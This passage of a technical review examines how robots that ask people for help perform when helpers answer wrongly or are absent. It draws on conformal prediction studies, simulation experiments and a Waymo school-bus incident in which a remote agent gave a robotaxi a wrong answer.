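KnowNo counts a task as failed whether the robot stops or does the wrong thing. In the microwave example, stopping leaves a metal bowl on the counter, while the wrong action leaves it in a running microwave. With an oracle, the robot carries out a wrong plan only when its set contains only one option and that option is wrong. With a fallible helper, it can also carry out wrong actions that a person has approved.

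The table splits the calculated losses for the kitchen robot into these two kinds, again with ε = 0.15 and h = 0.67.

| Helper | Bound on success | Tasks lost to wrong answers, per 100 | Tasks lost to missing answers, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, right 90% of the time | 0.78 | 7 | 0 |
| Always answers, right 80% of the time | 0.72 | 13 | 0 |
| Always answers, right 63% of the time | 0.60 | 25 | 0 |
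| Answers 70% of requests, always right | 0.65 | 0 | 20 |
| Answers 70% of requests, right 90% of the time | 0.60 | 5 | 20 |

A helper who always answers but is right only 63% of the time has the same bound as one who answers 70% of requests and is right on 90% of those. In 100 tasks, the first would give the robot up to 25 wrong answers and the second about 5. The difference hardly matters for a request like "Bring me a Coke", but the second helper is much safer where a wrong action can start a fire. The wrong-answer column is an upper limit on wrong actions, because some wrong answers would stop the robot when the correct option was on the list.

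### People choosing from prediction sets

The calculations treat αη as the same for every question, but experiments on people who use conformal prediction sets suggest that accuracy varies with the question. The participants labelled pictures or short texts with a classifier's prediction set as advice, and no robots were involved.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a pre-registered trial with 450 people recruited online. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a highlighted name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people worked without advice, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. Both kinds of advice contained the right label about equally often, and participants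 could choose a label that wasn't on the list.

People shown conformal sets did better than those shown three labels in all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the three-label group. This supports KnowNo's choice of short lists whose length varies with the model's uncertainty.

The same results are less encouraging about the helper. In the emotion task, 91.8% of the conformal sets contained the right label, but people picked it from those sets at most 64% of the time, even assuming that all their correct answers came from them. People were most accurate on sets with a single label, where KnowNo would have acted without asking. The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so a system that always used it would have been more accurate than people with advice. The model alone also did better on the Wikipedia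 names, but on the photographs people beat it with or without advice.

Accuracy also fell as the sets grew. For the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues gave another 50 people sets with the same coverage but an average of 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Their accuracy was lower, at 56.9%, mostly because fewer sets had just one label. But people without advice also did worse on the examples for which the model produced large sets, so some of the difficulty lay in the examples. Either explanation is a problem for the independence assumption, since the robot asks about the cases that confuse its model, and the same cases may confuse its helper.

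In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) showed people the same pictures with every list their conformal predictor could produce, to separate the effect of list length from that of picture difficulty. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people on 1,200 photographs blurred by noise. Among pictures of similar difficulty, except easy ones, people were right more often with shorter lists, provided the list contained the right label. So a longer list can lower η even when the question is the same.

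The effect is probably smaller when the robot asks about a person's wishes. The participants had to work out a fact about a blurred photograph, whereas someone who wants the plastic bowl already knows which one they want, however many bowls are on the list. The helper's task is more like the participants' when the robot asks about facts, such as which bowl is safe to heat or which fruit is rotten. The bound also holds without independence, as long as αη is averaged over the questions the robot actually asks that list the correct option. Estimating αη from easier questions would make the bound too high.

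### First options and missing options

People may also favour whichever option comes first. Cresswell and colleagues did not show participants the model's ranking of the labels, so their trial gives no evidence about this. This tendency could matter for KnowNo, which lists the options in order of confidence when several would be acceptable and asks the person to choose the highest acceptable one. If a hurried person always chose the first option, the robot would do what it would have done without asking.

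A person can also do better than the bound guarantees. If the list lacks the right option, KnowNo's user stops the robot, but a user who could say "neither, I meant the glass one" might rescue the task. Such rescues could raise the success rate by at most ε, the share of tasks in which the correct option is missing.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested a similar freedom by comparing two versions of their system. The strict version required people to choose a label from the list, while the lenient version also let them select "Other" and then any label. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive setting of the failure rate. With the lenient version, there were fewer cases where people supplied the right label when the list lacked it than cases where they answered wrongly when the list included it.

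This count doesn't fully explain the strict version's advantage, because it includes wrong choices from within the list, which the strict version also allows. To explain the advantage, people would have to have gone outside the list too often when it contained the right answer. A person who knows which bowl they want has little reason to do that, so a home robot should probably offer "none of these", even though the experiment favoured the strict list.

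The benefit of the lists is also uncertain. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) reports a large pre-registered online experiment in which, on easy images, prediction sets were no better than showing the model's top one or top few labels, and sometimes worse. Sets, particularly small ones, had some advantage on images unlike the model's training images. But coverage is least certain on unfamiliar images, because the guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration examples.

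A list also leaves open how a person should use it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is "underdefined", because a set doesn't give the probability of each option. One person might pick the most familiar option, while another might use the list only to check a choice they had already made. In KnowNo, the correct use is clear to anyone who knows their own goal, because they only have to find it on the list.

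### Choosing the threshold to suit the person

One way to relax the assumption of a perfect helper is to measure how people choose and set the threshold accordingly. When ε is small, the lists are long and people choose badly from them, and when it is large, the lists omit the right answer too often. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for the value in between at which people are most often right, and tested the result in simulations.

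Their search relied on a formula for how experts choose. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez replaced the formula with people's actual answers and the assumption that someone who finds the right label in a long list would also find it in a shorter list that still contains it.

The assumption greatly reduces the testing needed. With 120 calibration pictures, the program has only 120 thresholds to compare. It starts with the middle one and shows a person the resulting list. If the person answers correctly, the program infers that they would also succeed with every shorter list that contains the right label and fail with every list that lacks it. If they fail even though the list contains the right label, it infers that they would also fail with every longer list. Each answer gives the result for at least half of the remaining thresholds, so about seven answers cover all 120 once. The program repeats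 this with new pictures and drops thresholds that are clearly worse.

In the study, the thresholds found this way gave higher accuracy than the one from the 2022 method. The researchers could not check the assumption directly, because nobody sees two lists for the same picture in exactly the same state of mind. When they scrambled the recorded answers to make violations common in every picture, accuracy at the chosen threshold was only 3.8% below the best available.

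A household robot could use the same search to find the best ε for its owner, but it would have to learn the right answer after each question. A classifier's trainers have the true labels, whereas a robot that puts the soda in the wrong drawer because its owner misspoke may never find out about the mistake.

Optimising for average accuracy can still cause some people to fail who would have been right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) sets a limit on how often this happens. Under the same assumption about shorter lists, it happens exactly when the person would be right alone and the list lacks the right option, so researchers can estimate the rate from answers that people gave without any list, before anyone uses the system.

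They then use conformal risk control, a form of calibration that limits an average loss, to find thresholds that keep the estimated harm below a chosen value. On answers from two studies with people, reducing harm involved a trade-off with accuracy. If a robot's user always knows what they want, every question whose list of options leaves out their choice does harm in this sense. The user can stop the robot, but could have completed the task if it had asked an open question such as "What should I put in the microwave?"

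### Mistakes in the calibration data

People also supply the labels that set the threshold. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez cite research that found conformal prediction robust to noisy labels. In KnowNo, labeling mistakes often make the threshold more conservative, because someone who marks the wrong option as correct has usually chosen one in which the model had little confidence. The scenario then gets a high score, which raises the threshold score q̂ and makes the prediction sets larger.

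Suppose that 40 of 400 labels are wrong and that these 40 have the highest scores. For ε = 0.15, KnowNo takes the 341st smallest score, which is now the 341st of the 360 scores from correct labels, so coverage rises from about 85% to about 94%. If 60 labels are wrong in this way, the 341st score comes from a wrong label, and the robot may put nearly every option on its list. Random labelling mistakes lead the robot to ask more questions, which protects coverage but gives a fallible helper more chances to answer wrongly. The opposite happens if people mistakenly choose options that the model already rates highly, because the model's confidence then looks correct and the lists shrink.

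Some methods treat the person's judgement as the truth. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person watches a robot carry out a task a handful of times and stops it whenever they think it has reached an unsafe state. The method uses these stops to calibrate a warning system so that it misses no more than a chosen share of such states in future. The researchers tested it on simulated flying robots, on policies that control a robot from camera images, and on a real quadcopter that switched to a backup safety mode after a warning. The guarantee covers only states that the person would judge unsafe, so it does not extend to hazards they never noticed.

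Another option is to fit the system on data that includes the helper's mistakes. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) does this for systems that combine a person's prediction with a model's. Its theory assumes that the person's predictions are well calibrated. To see what happens when they aren't, the researchers added random errors or a systematic bias to human answers, both in the data used to fit the combination and in the test data, as would happen in deployment. The pattern the theory predicts held in 55 of 56 comparisons. The paper offers no remedy for cases where the assumption fails, and its experiment concerns combined predictions, not a robot's questions.

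Developers could apply the same principle to KnowNo by putting the robot's questions to its future users before deployment. If people answered 180 of 200 questions correctly, a standard calculation would put their true accuracy above about 0.86 with 95% confidence. If every question were answered, that would support a lower bound of about 0.76 on the kitchen robot's success rate. Like Liu and colleagues' threshold, this bound would hold only while the helper stayed the same. People might get better at answering, or become less careful once the novelty wore off.

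### Helpers who change and helpers who rarely step in

Calibrating in advance doesn't help if the helper changes later. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the robot adjust its uncertainty estimate while it works. In interactive imitation learning, a robot first copies an expert's demonstrations and then tries the task itself. The expert sometimes takes over, and the robot later trains on those corrections.

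In their method, ConformalDAgger, the robot surrounds its planned movement with an interval that should contain the expert's movement. It asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. Whenever it sees what the expert actually does, it updates the width q:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ/p)(miss − ε)

Here "miss" is 1 if the expert's movement fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, ε is the share of misses the robot should tolerate, γ is the step size, and p is the probability that the robot sees the expert's movement at that moment. If the robot doesn't see the movement, q stays the same.

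With γ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.2, a miss widens the interval by 0.225 and a hit narrows it by 0.025, so the changes balance at one miss for every nine hits. Dividing by p compensates for missing feedback, so a correction from an expert who steps in one time in five gets five times the weight. In the long run, the share of misses approaches ε, whatever order the situations come in. Zhao and colleagues point out that real deployments are finite, so this guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a robot that works for an hour.

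In a simulated test of the method, a robot arm had to put a cup where the expert wanted it, and the expert changed the location after several episodes. The expert's share of the steps rose from about 20% to about 60% in the first episode after the change. With EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help based partly on whether several trained copies of the robot's policy disagree, it rose only to about 30%. The copies had all learned from demonstrations with the old location, so they could agree with one another and still be wrong.

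In a second test, a person used a virtual-reality controller to teach a real arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for more help after the switch, and after retraining it produced a clearer zigzag than EnsembleDAgger did. Unlike the simulated expert, an oracle whose goal could change, the real person controlled the arm slightly unsteadily. This made the robot somewhat uncertain even before the switch, but not enough to make it ask for help.

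ConformalDAgger therefore drops the assumption that the right answer stays the same, and it can learn even when people seldom volunteer corrections. Zhao and colleagues still assume that a person who is asked always responds, so α is 1 for the robot's own requests. In principle, p could include unanswered requests, but their experiments don't test this.

They also treat the expert's movement as correct by definition. A movement can fall outside the interval because the expert's hand slipped or because the expert deliberately changed strategy, and the robot widens the interval in both cases. It may then ask more questions, and it will later train on the slip.

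## How often do people give robots wrong answers?

The previous section's calculations used invented accuracies for the helpers. Real people's accuracy, η, depends heavily on what the robot asks and what the helper can see. In one set of experiments, remote operators succeeded every time with some camera images and almost never with others.

### The wording of the question

A delivery robot lost in an office building might stop someone and ask "Where am I?" The reply "near the kitchen" may be true, but the robot can't use it if its map doesn't label the kitchen. "Am I outside room 204?" is easier to answer, but a hurried person may say yes without looking at the door. The robot could also describe its surroundings or say how unsure it is, so that the person understands what it needs to know.

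When Rosenthal and colleagues built their planning model in 2011, they cited *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) as evidence that people who help robots may not be accurate. The model gives each person a separate accuracy value, η, but this value doesn't change with how the robot words its question.

Errors reduce the value of a question quickly. If either of two cups could be the right one, with equal probability, a yes-or-no question that separates them provides one bit of information when the answer is always correct. When the answer is correct with probability η, the information falls to

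1 + η log₂ η + (1 − η) log₂ (1 − η)

When a yes-or-no question splits the candidates evenly, an oracle's answer provides 1 bit of information. A helper who is right with probability η provides 0.53 bits at η = 0.9 and only 0.28 bits at η = 0.8. A robot that picks questions only by how well they divide the candidates will therefore overrate the ones that people find hard.

*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) considers the risk of wrong answers when a robot has to pick one of several similar objects. Its method chooses a visual attribute to ask about, such as colour or shape, based on how much it would narrow the choice and how easily a person could answer. A hard question may bring a wrong or uncertain reply and then further questions. A vision-language model writes the question. People rated the questions as easy to answer, which doesn't measure how many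 answers were correct, though people probably make fewer mistakes with questions they find easy.

### What the helper can see

Better wording can't help a person who can't see the answer. Cai and Mostofi (2016), in *Asking for Help with the Right Question by Predicting Human Visual Performance*, studied a robot vehicle that had to find a person at each of several sites on a university campus and could send a camera image to a remote operator to ask for help. In one example with four sites, the robot's vision software found the people at two of them by itself. At the third, the software failed but a human could easily spot the person. At the fourth, humans also had trouble, so the robot needed to drive closer and take a better picture.

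To tell such cases apart, Cai and Mostofi trained a neural network to predict the probability that a human would find the person in a given image. The training data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had searched for people in images. They report a normalised mean squared error of 0.0199 on a large validation set, about a tenth that of the best earlier method. For each site, the robot then chooses whether to rely on its own vision, ask the operator or move closer, within a limited energy budget.

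The method in effect uses a different η for every image. Suppose the robot would find the person with probability 0.1 in image A and 0.3 in image B, and can ask only one question. If it asks about the image it is less sure of, it sends A. But if people succeed with probability 0.1 on A and 0.95 on B, sending A doesn't improve the chance of finding the person, while sending B raises it by 0.65, before any penalty for asking.

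Real images produced gaps this large. Cai and Mostofi describe three campus experiments in which the robot started at a crossroads, with a person somewhere along each road, and could ask one question. They compared their method with a benchmark. At the first crossroads, the benchmark sent the operator an image in which people had almost no chance of finding anyone. At the second, the operator's chance of success was 0.27 with the benchmark's image and 1 with their method's image. At the third, the chances were 0.12 and 1.

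The average probability of finding each person rose from 0.69 to 0.96 at the first crossroads, from 0.71 to 1 at the second and from 0.77 to 1 at the third. The operator's answers don't account for all of this improvement, because the robot also made better choices about when to drive closer.

The crowd-workers knew that every image contained a person, which makes the task easier than real surveillance, where an operator can also answer that nobody is there or mistake a bush for a person. The predictor therefore estimates how often people find someone who is present, and a robot would need other data to predict false alarms.

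### Advice that misleads the helper

A remote operator may rely on software that suggests what has gone wrong and what to do about it. Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova (2020), in *A Tale of Two Suggestions*, tested what happens when those suggestions are sometimes wrong. They recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk, most of whom had interacted with a robot no more than three times a year. Each person was asked to help a robot fetch a cup and bring it to the couch in a mock apartment. The participants believed they were controlling the robot, but the interface was playing recordings from a set of 285 videos.

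The robot started in one of four kinds of trouble, such as objects not being where it expected them or a jug hiding the cup. At each step, the participant could choose from 11 diagnoses and had to pick one of 17 actions, with a limit of 20 actions in total. Each of the ten conditions had 20 participants. In one condition, they got no suggestions. In the others, they got suggested diagnoses, recommended actions or both, and these were right 80%, 90% or 100% of the time.

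Across the ten groups, the median participant chose the best next action 50% to 76% of the time and a correct diagnosis 59% to 86% of the time. The range for actions understates how useful the helpers were, because a suboptimal action might only make the recovery longer. All 20 people who got error-free action recommendations solved the robot's problem. The group with the lowest success rate, 60%, got only diagnoses, 90% of which were accurate.

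Recommended actions helped people more than suggested diagnoses did. Across the conditions with suggestions, people solved the problem less often when the suggestions were 90% accurate than when they were 80% or 100% accurate. Banerjee and colleagues think people probably trusted the 90% system too much. The drop at 90% seemed to be absent when people saw both diagnoses and recommended actions, so the researchers advise showing both.

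The timing of the errors makes this explanation less certain. In the 90% conditions, the wrong suggestions came at the second and twelfth actions, while in the 80% conditions they came at the second, fifth, twelfth and fifteenth. The error pattern was therefore the same for the first four actions, and a participant could fix three of the four problems in three or four actions. Any effect of the accuracy level must come from people who took longer. A second error at the fifth action may have made them more careful, but the difference could also be due to chance. A success rate of 60% in a group of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

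These results are relevant to robots like KnowNo, because the list of options they show is also a form of advice. If the list leaves out the right action, a trusting helper may choose a wrong one instead of stopping the robot.

People don't always accept what a robot suggests, though. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which interviewers mentioned objects that had not been in a scene and later asked witnesses about them. When the interviewers were human, witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of people not given the false information. When a small humanoid robot followed the same script, the false information had no effect. The witnesses had their own memories of the scene, whereas Banerjee and colleagues' participants were unfamiliar with the robot. A robot's wrong suggestion may therefore do less harm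 when the robot is asking which cup someone wants than when it is asking a stranger how to fix its navigation.

### Wrong turns in simulation

In simulation, researchers can set the error rate and measure how much it hurts performance. *Just Ask* (Chi et al., 2019) did this with an agent that follows written directions through scanned buildings, using the Room-to-Room collection that HANNA's helpers also drew on. The directions can be unclear. In one case, the agent is told to stop right before the bed, but it can see the doors of two bedrooms. When the agent asks for help, the simulated user replies with the next move on the shortest path to the goal. The agent succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal.

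Chi and colleagues compared two ways of deciding when to ask. The simpler one is the confusion rule against which Singh and colleagues later tested *Ask4Help*. It compares the gap between the two highest probabilities with a confusion threshold:

p₁ − p₂ < threshold

Asking for help when the scores for two options are close needs no extra training. If the agent gives one door 0.45 and the other 0.35, the difference of 0.10 is below a threshold of 0.5, so it asks. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.1, the difference is 0.7, so it goes ahead.

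The second method adds "ask" to the list of moves, and the agent learns by reinforcement learning when to use it. Each question brings a penalty. The agent also receives two rewards at every step, one for getting closer to the goal and one for staying near the route in the written directions:

closer = d(current position, goal) − d(next position, goal)

on route = −d(next position, nearest point on the route)

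Here d is distance. Without the second reward, the agent asked at every step. Chi and colleagues suggest that following the route more closely leaves less ambiguity to ask about.

With perfect answers, the simpler method did better. In buildings the agent had never seen, it succeeded in 47.1% of tasks without asking. The simpler method, with a confusion threshold of 0.5, succeeded in 80.7% and asked 1.99 questions per task. The agent with the learned ask action succeeded in 73.2% and asked 1.92 questions per task when the penalty was 0.1. With a penalty of 0.5, it asked only 0.15 questions per task and succeeded in 49.4%, barely better than never asking.

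Chi and colleagues then let the user make mistakes. With probability C, the reply is a wrong direction, and directions close to the right one are more likely than distant ones. If the right direction is at angle θ* and the wrong ones are at angles θᵢ, the probability of each wrong direction is

P(i) = exp(−|θ* − θᵢ|) / sum over all wrong directions j of exp(−|θ* − θⱼ|)

Suppose the wrong directions are 30, 90 and 180 degrees away from the right one, or 0.52, 1.57 and 3.14 radians. The exponentials of the negated angles are 0.592, 0.208 and 0.043, which add up to 0.843. Dividing each by this sum gives the probabilities of the three directions when the user makes a mistake, about 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. At C = 0.2, the user gives the right direction 80% of the time, the one 30 degrees away 14% of the time, the one 90 degrees away 5% of the time and the opposite one 1% of the time. If the angles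 were in degrees, the same formula would pick the direction 30 degrees away almost every time the user made a mistake.

The two methods responded very differently to the mistakes:

| Share of wrong answers (C) | Learned ask action: success | Questions per task | Confusion threshold: success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.2% | 1.92 | 80.7% | 1.99 |
| 10% | 73.1% | 2.25 | 74.3% | 1.99 |
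| 20% | 73.1% | 2.69 | 68.8% | 1.99 |
| 30% | 73.2% | 3.55 | 61.9% | 1.99 |
| 40% | 72.2% | 4.44 | 56.2% | 1.94 |

The agent with the confusion threshold loses about six points for every ten extra wrong answers in a hundred. A simple model reproduces much of this decline. If the agent asks two questions per task and needs both answers to be right, it keeps (1 − C)² of the 33.6 points it gained by asking:

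success ≈ 47.1 + 33.6 × (1 − C)²

This gives 74.3%, 68.6%, 63.6% and 59.2% for the four error rates. The first two are within 0.2 points of the measured results. The last two are too high, probably because wrong answers also make the agent fail some tasks that it would have completed alone. The close match at low error rates may be partly luck, since two questions is an average and some tasks involve more.

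The agent with the learned ask action kept its success rate almost constant by asking more. At C = 0.4 it asked 4.44 questions per task and got about 1.8 wrong answers. Chi and colleagues prefer this behaviour because the agent adjusts to the noise. But the user has to answer 2.3 times as many questions, and the agent interrupts the least accurate users most often.

The ranking of the two methods also changes with the error rate. In this simulation, the confusion threshold is ahead by 7.5 points with an oracle, the two are level when about 12% of answers are wrong, and the learned method is ahead by 4.3 points at 20%. A researcher who tested both only with an oracle would choose the confusion threshold, even if the robot's real helpers made enough mistakes for the learned method to do better. The learned method's advantage depends partly on how many questions the user will tolerate, since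 at the 20% error rate it asked 2.69 per task and the threshold method asked 1.99.

### Do real mistakes look like this?

Chi and colleagues' noise model is more realistic than a random choice among all directions, since someone giving directions is more likely to be slightly wrong than to point the opposite way. But even a small error can be serious. For example, it can send the robot into the wrong bedroom if two doors are 30 degrees apart from where the robot stands.

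Someone facing the robot may also make a large mistake by confusing the robot's left with their own. If the correct direction is 60 degrees to the robot's left, this person will send it 60 degrees to its right, which is 120 degrees off. If the only other wrong direction is 30 degrees from the correct one, the noise model would choose the mirrored direction in 17% of mistakes, but this person might choose it in nearly all of theirs. A robot could prevent many of these errors by showing a picture with the possible directions marked, as Chi and colleagues suggest when they imagine the agent sending a snapshot to the user's phone.

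The simulated user also makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere. Chi and colleagues attribute real users' errors partly to the complexity of buildings as three-dimensional spaces, which suggests that errors should be more common where the layout is confusing. In Cai and Mostofi's experiments, people's success depended strongly on the particular image, and it may also depend on the particular part of a building, such as a staircase.

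Asking again helps less when a helper's errors cluster. If a helper is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a robot that asks three times and follows the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the helper is always right in four places out of five and always wrong in the fifth, the robot is still right only 80% of the time. Rosenthal and colleagues model people in the second way. In *Just Ask*, each answer is drawn independently, so an agent that asks more can recover from errors that a real person might repeat.

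Repeated errors cause more damage if the robot learns from the answers. In another experiment, Chi and colleagues retrained their agent on routes it had taken with help from a simulated user, in this case the oracle. The agent then succeeded in 55.4% of new tasks in the same buildings without asking anything, compared with 50.4% for an agent trained on automatically generated directions. If a real user kept sending it to the wrong bedroom, the agent would learn the wrong route and might stop asking about it.

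More recent work also uses a single error rate. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a model looks at eight frames from a robot's failed attempt at a task and chooses the cause of the failure from a list. It can also consult an instrument or ask a scripted helper that answers correctly 80% of the time. The helper is deliberately fallible because, according to the paper, "a perfect answerer would build the pro-dialogue conclusion into the apparatus".

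For example, if the penalty for asking is 0.1, a model that is right 75% of the time on its own would gain 0.15 by asking an oracle but lose 0.05 by asking this helper.

The 0.80 is a setting, not a measurement of how people behave. The scripted helper's replies also don't depend on how the model words its question, so a vague question gets a correct answer as often as a clear one. Nothing in this setup teaches a model to ask well, although the wording might determine whether a person could answer at all.

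### A wrong answer on a public road

Robots already in service also get wrong answers. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, drove past a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists the case as open in its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

*Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Land Line, summarizes the NTSB's preliminary findings on a robotaxi that passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop, and it asked remote assistance staff, who answer questions from vehicles in service, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past the bus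 before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The robotaxi then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody crashed.

The robotaxi had done the right thing before it asked. If it had treated the bus as active until the stop arms folded in, it would have lost only some time. A wrong "yes" would have left the car waiting behind a bus it could have passed, while a wrong "no" sent it past a bus that might have had children getting on or off. A single η for the agent counts both errors equally, even though the second is much more dangerous.

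The question also combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. If the robotaxi had asked them separately, the answers would have shown which fact the agent had got wrong, and the car could have compared each answer with what its cameras detected.

As a safeguard, a robot could ask a second agent before acting on the more dangerous answer. In an invented example where each agent wrongly says "no" in 2% of cases, both will be wrong in 0.04% of cases if their errors are independent. If half of each agent's errors come from a poor camera view that would mislead anyone, both will be wrong in about 1% of cases, and the second agent only halves the risk. Nearly everyone failed on some of Cai and Mostofi's images, so such shared errors are possible.

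Most public information about these cars concerns their violations, not the replies of remote staff. Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). By the time the NTSB opened its investigation, the count in Austin had reached at least two dozen, including at least four after a software update meant to fix the problem, according to CBS News's *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, and do so better than human drivers.

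In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Estimating η for the remote staff would instead require counting how many such questions they answered over the same months and how many of their replies were wrong, including wrong replies that caused no violation and that nobody outside the company would have noticed.

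## What happens when nobody is there to answer?

The robotaxi in Austin got a wrong answer, but a robot may also get no answer, because the person it asks has gone home, is on the phone or is busy with another robot. The first section's formula for a single decision, α(η − p − λ), assumes that a robot without an answer does as well as if it had never asked, so a lower availability α only shrinks the gain from asking. An agent that learned its task with an oracle present may do much worse when it gets no answer.

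### A teacher who is sometimes away

*Good Time to Ask* reports the clearest test of what happens when nobody answers. A simulated robot has to find one object, such as an apple or a dish sponge, in a kitchen where the objects are in different places for each task. It has a colour camera and a depth sensor, and it can turn, tilt its view, move forward 25 centimetres, stop or ask for help. To succeed, it must stop within a metre of the object, with the object in view, in at most 500 steps. It receives a reward of 10 for success and loses 0.01 for every step, so asking for help carries the same penalty as any other action.

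The robot always asks "Is the target object in view?" The simulated helper, which the researchers call the teacher, replies with a mask, a copy of the camera image in which every pixel that belongs to the object is 1 and every other pixel is 0. The mask shows the robot exactly where the object is in its view, which is much more than a yes or no would tell it.

Most of the benefit comes from how much this answer tells the agent. In kitchens and with objects it had trained on, the agent succeeded in 70.9% of tasks with the mask, compared with 35.2% for an agent that could not ask. When the answer was only yes or no, success was 32.8%, slightly worse than not asking. A sentence giving the object's colour, rough distance and position in the picture worked about as well as the mask (74.3%).

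The researchers trained three agents, with the teacher present in 100%, 75% or 25% of episodes. The two agents with a part-time teacher also received an input indicating whether it was present. The researchers then tested all three agents with the teacher present throughout and with the teacher absent. The table gives success rates for objects the agents had trained on.

| Teacher in training | Familiar kitchens, teacher absent | Familiar kitchens, teacher present | New kitchens, teacher absent | New kitchens, teacher present |
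|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (agent can't ask) | 35.2% | – | 18.6% | – |
| Every episode | 4.8% | 70.9% | 1.3% | 71.4% |
| 75% of episodes | 33.9% | 72.1% | 18.1% | 50.1% |
| 25% of episodes | 40.6% | 51.6% | 23.1% | 35.7% |

The agent with the constant teacher did twice as well as the agent that couldn't ask for help, but when the teacher left, it found the object only 4.8% of the time, about one seventh as often as an agent that had never had any help.

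Mixing in episodes without a teacher prevented this collapse. In familiar kitchens, the agent trained with the 75% teacher did as well as the constantly helped one when the teacher was there, and about as well as the agent without help when it wasn't. New kitchens are the more relevant comparison, because a household robot will work in a kitchen it has never seen. There, with the teacher present, the part-time agents succeeded in 50.1% and 35.7% of tasks, against 71.4% for the agent that had always had help. When the object was new as well, such as a cup, the part-time agents did worse with the teacher's help (8.6% and 6.6%) than the agent that couldn't ask did alone (11.9%).

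### Why the agent comes to depend on its teacher

An agent with a mask doesn't need to know what an apple looks like. It can turn, ask, and walk towards the 1s in the mask. It is rewarded for reaching the object, however it finds it, so if it always gets a mask, it has little reason to learn to recognise objects. When the masks stop, it has no practice in searching without them. It may also treat a missing mask as a sign that the object is not in view and walk past it.

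The success rates in new kitchens support this explanation. The success rate of the agent that couldn't ask fell by almost half there, presumably because it had learned what its practice kitchens looked like. The constantly helped agent's success rate didn't fall, because a mask looks the same in every kitchen. That agent also asked more often in new kitchens, on 42% of its steps compared with 35% in familiar ones. The agent with the 25% teacher asked on 17% of its steps in new kitchens and 16% in familiar ones.

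Many of these questions came late. The researchers kept a list of every position the object could still occupy and lowered the likelihood of each position as the agent looked at it. They measured the agent's remaining uncertainty as

U = (sum of the likelihoods) − (largest likelihood)

U is zero when only one position remains. A question counts as "vapid" if U has already fallen below a tenth of its starting value, at which point the agent should have a good idea where the object is. In familiar kitchens, 58% of the constantly helped agent's questions were vapid, compared with 75% and 86% for the part-time agents. The researchers caution that the measure assumes a perfect memory, which their agents lack. Even so, the agents seem to have used the teacher partly as a second camera, and the penalty of 0.01 per question gave them little reason to ask less often.

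How often the teacher should be away in training depends on how often the helper will be away in use. If a helper is present for a share α of tasks, an agent's average success is

α × (success with the teacher) + (1 − α) × (success without)

In familiar kitchens, the helper must be there for more than 46% of tasks for the agent trained with a constant teacher to beat the agent that can't ask. In new kitchens, the agent with the constant teacher is the best of the four when the helper is there for more than 44% of tasks. Between 26% and 44%, the agent with the 75% teacher does best, and below 26%, the agent with the 25% teacher does. A developer who tests only with an oracle would always choose the agent with the constant teacher.

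These break-even points are approximate, since the researchers report one success rate per training method and another training run might move it by a few points. The experiment also makes absence easy to handle, because the teacher is there for the whole episode or not at all, and the agent knows which from the start. When the teacher is there, its answers are always right. A robot in a building often finds out that nobody is there by asking and getting no answer.

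### Help in an office building

Rosenthal and colleagues studied this situation with their CoBot robots, which carry objects and messages around an office building. The robots can find their way but have no arms, so they can't pick up a parcel or press a lift button. Similarly, a fetch-and-carry robot for office workers with impaired movement may need somebody to load or unload it.

Earlier work had often assumed a supervisor who watches the robot and is always free to help. In a study published online in 2011, Rosenthal and colleagues looked instead at people who work in the building and benefit from the robot's deliveries. Several were willing to help, but their work schedules limited when they could, and those who were free were not always near the robot. HANNA's helpers are also scattered, but they are always available at their locations.

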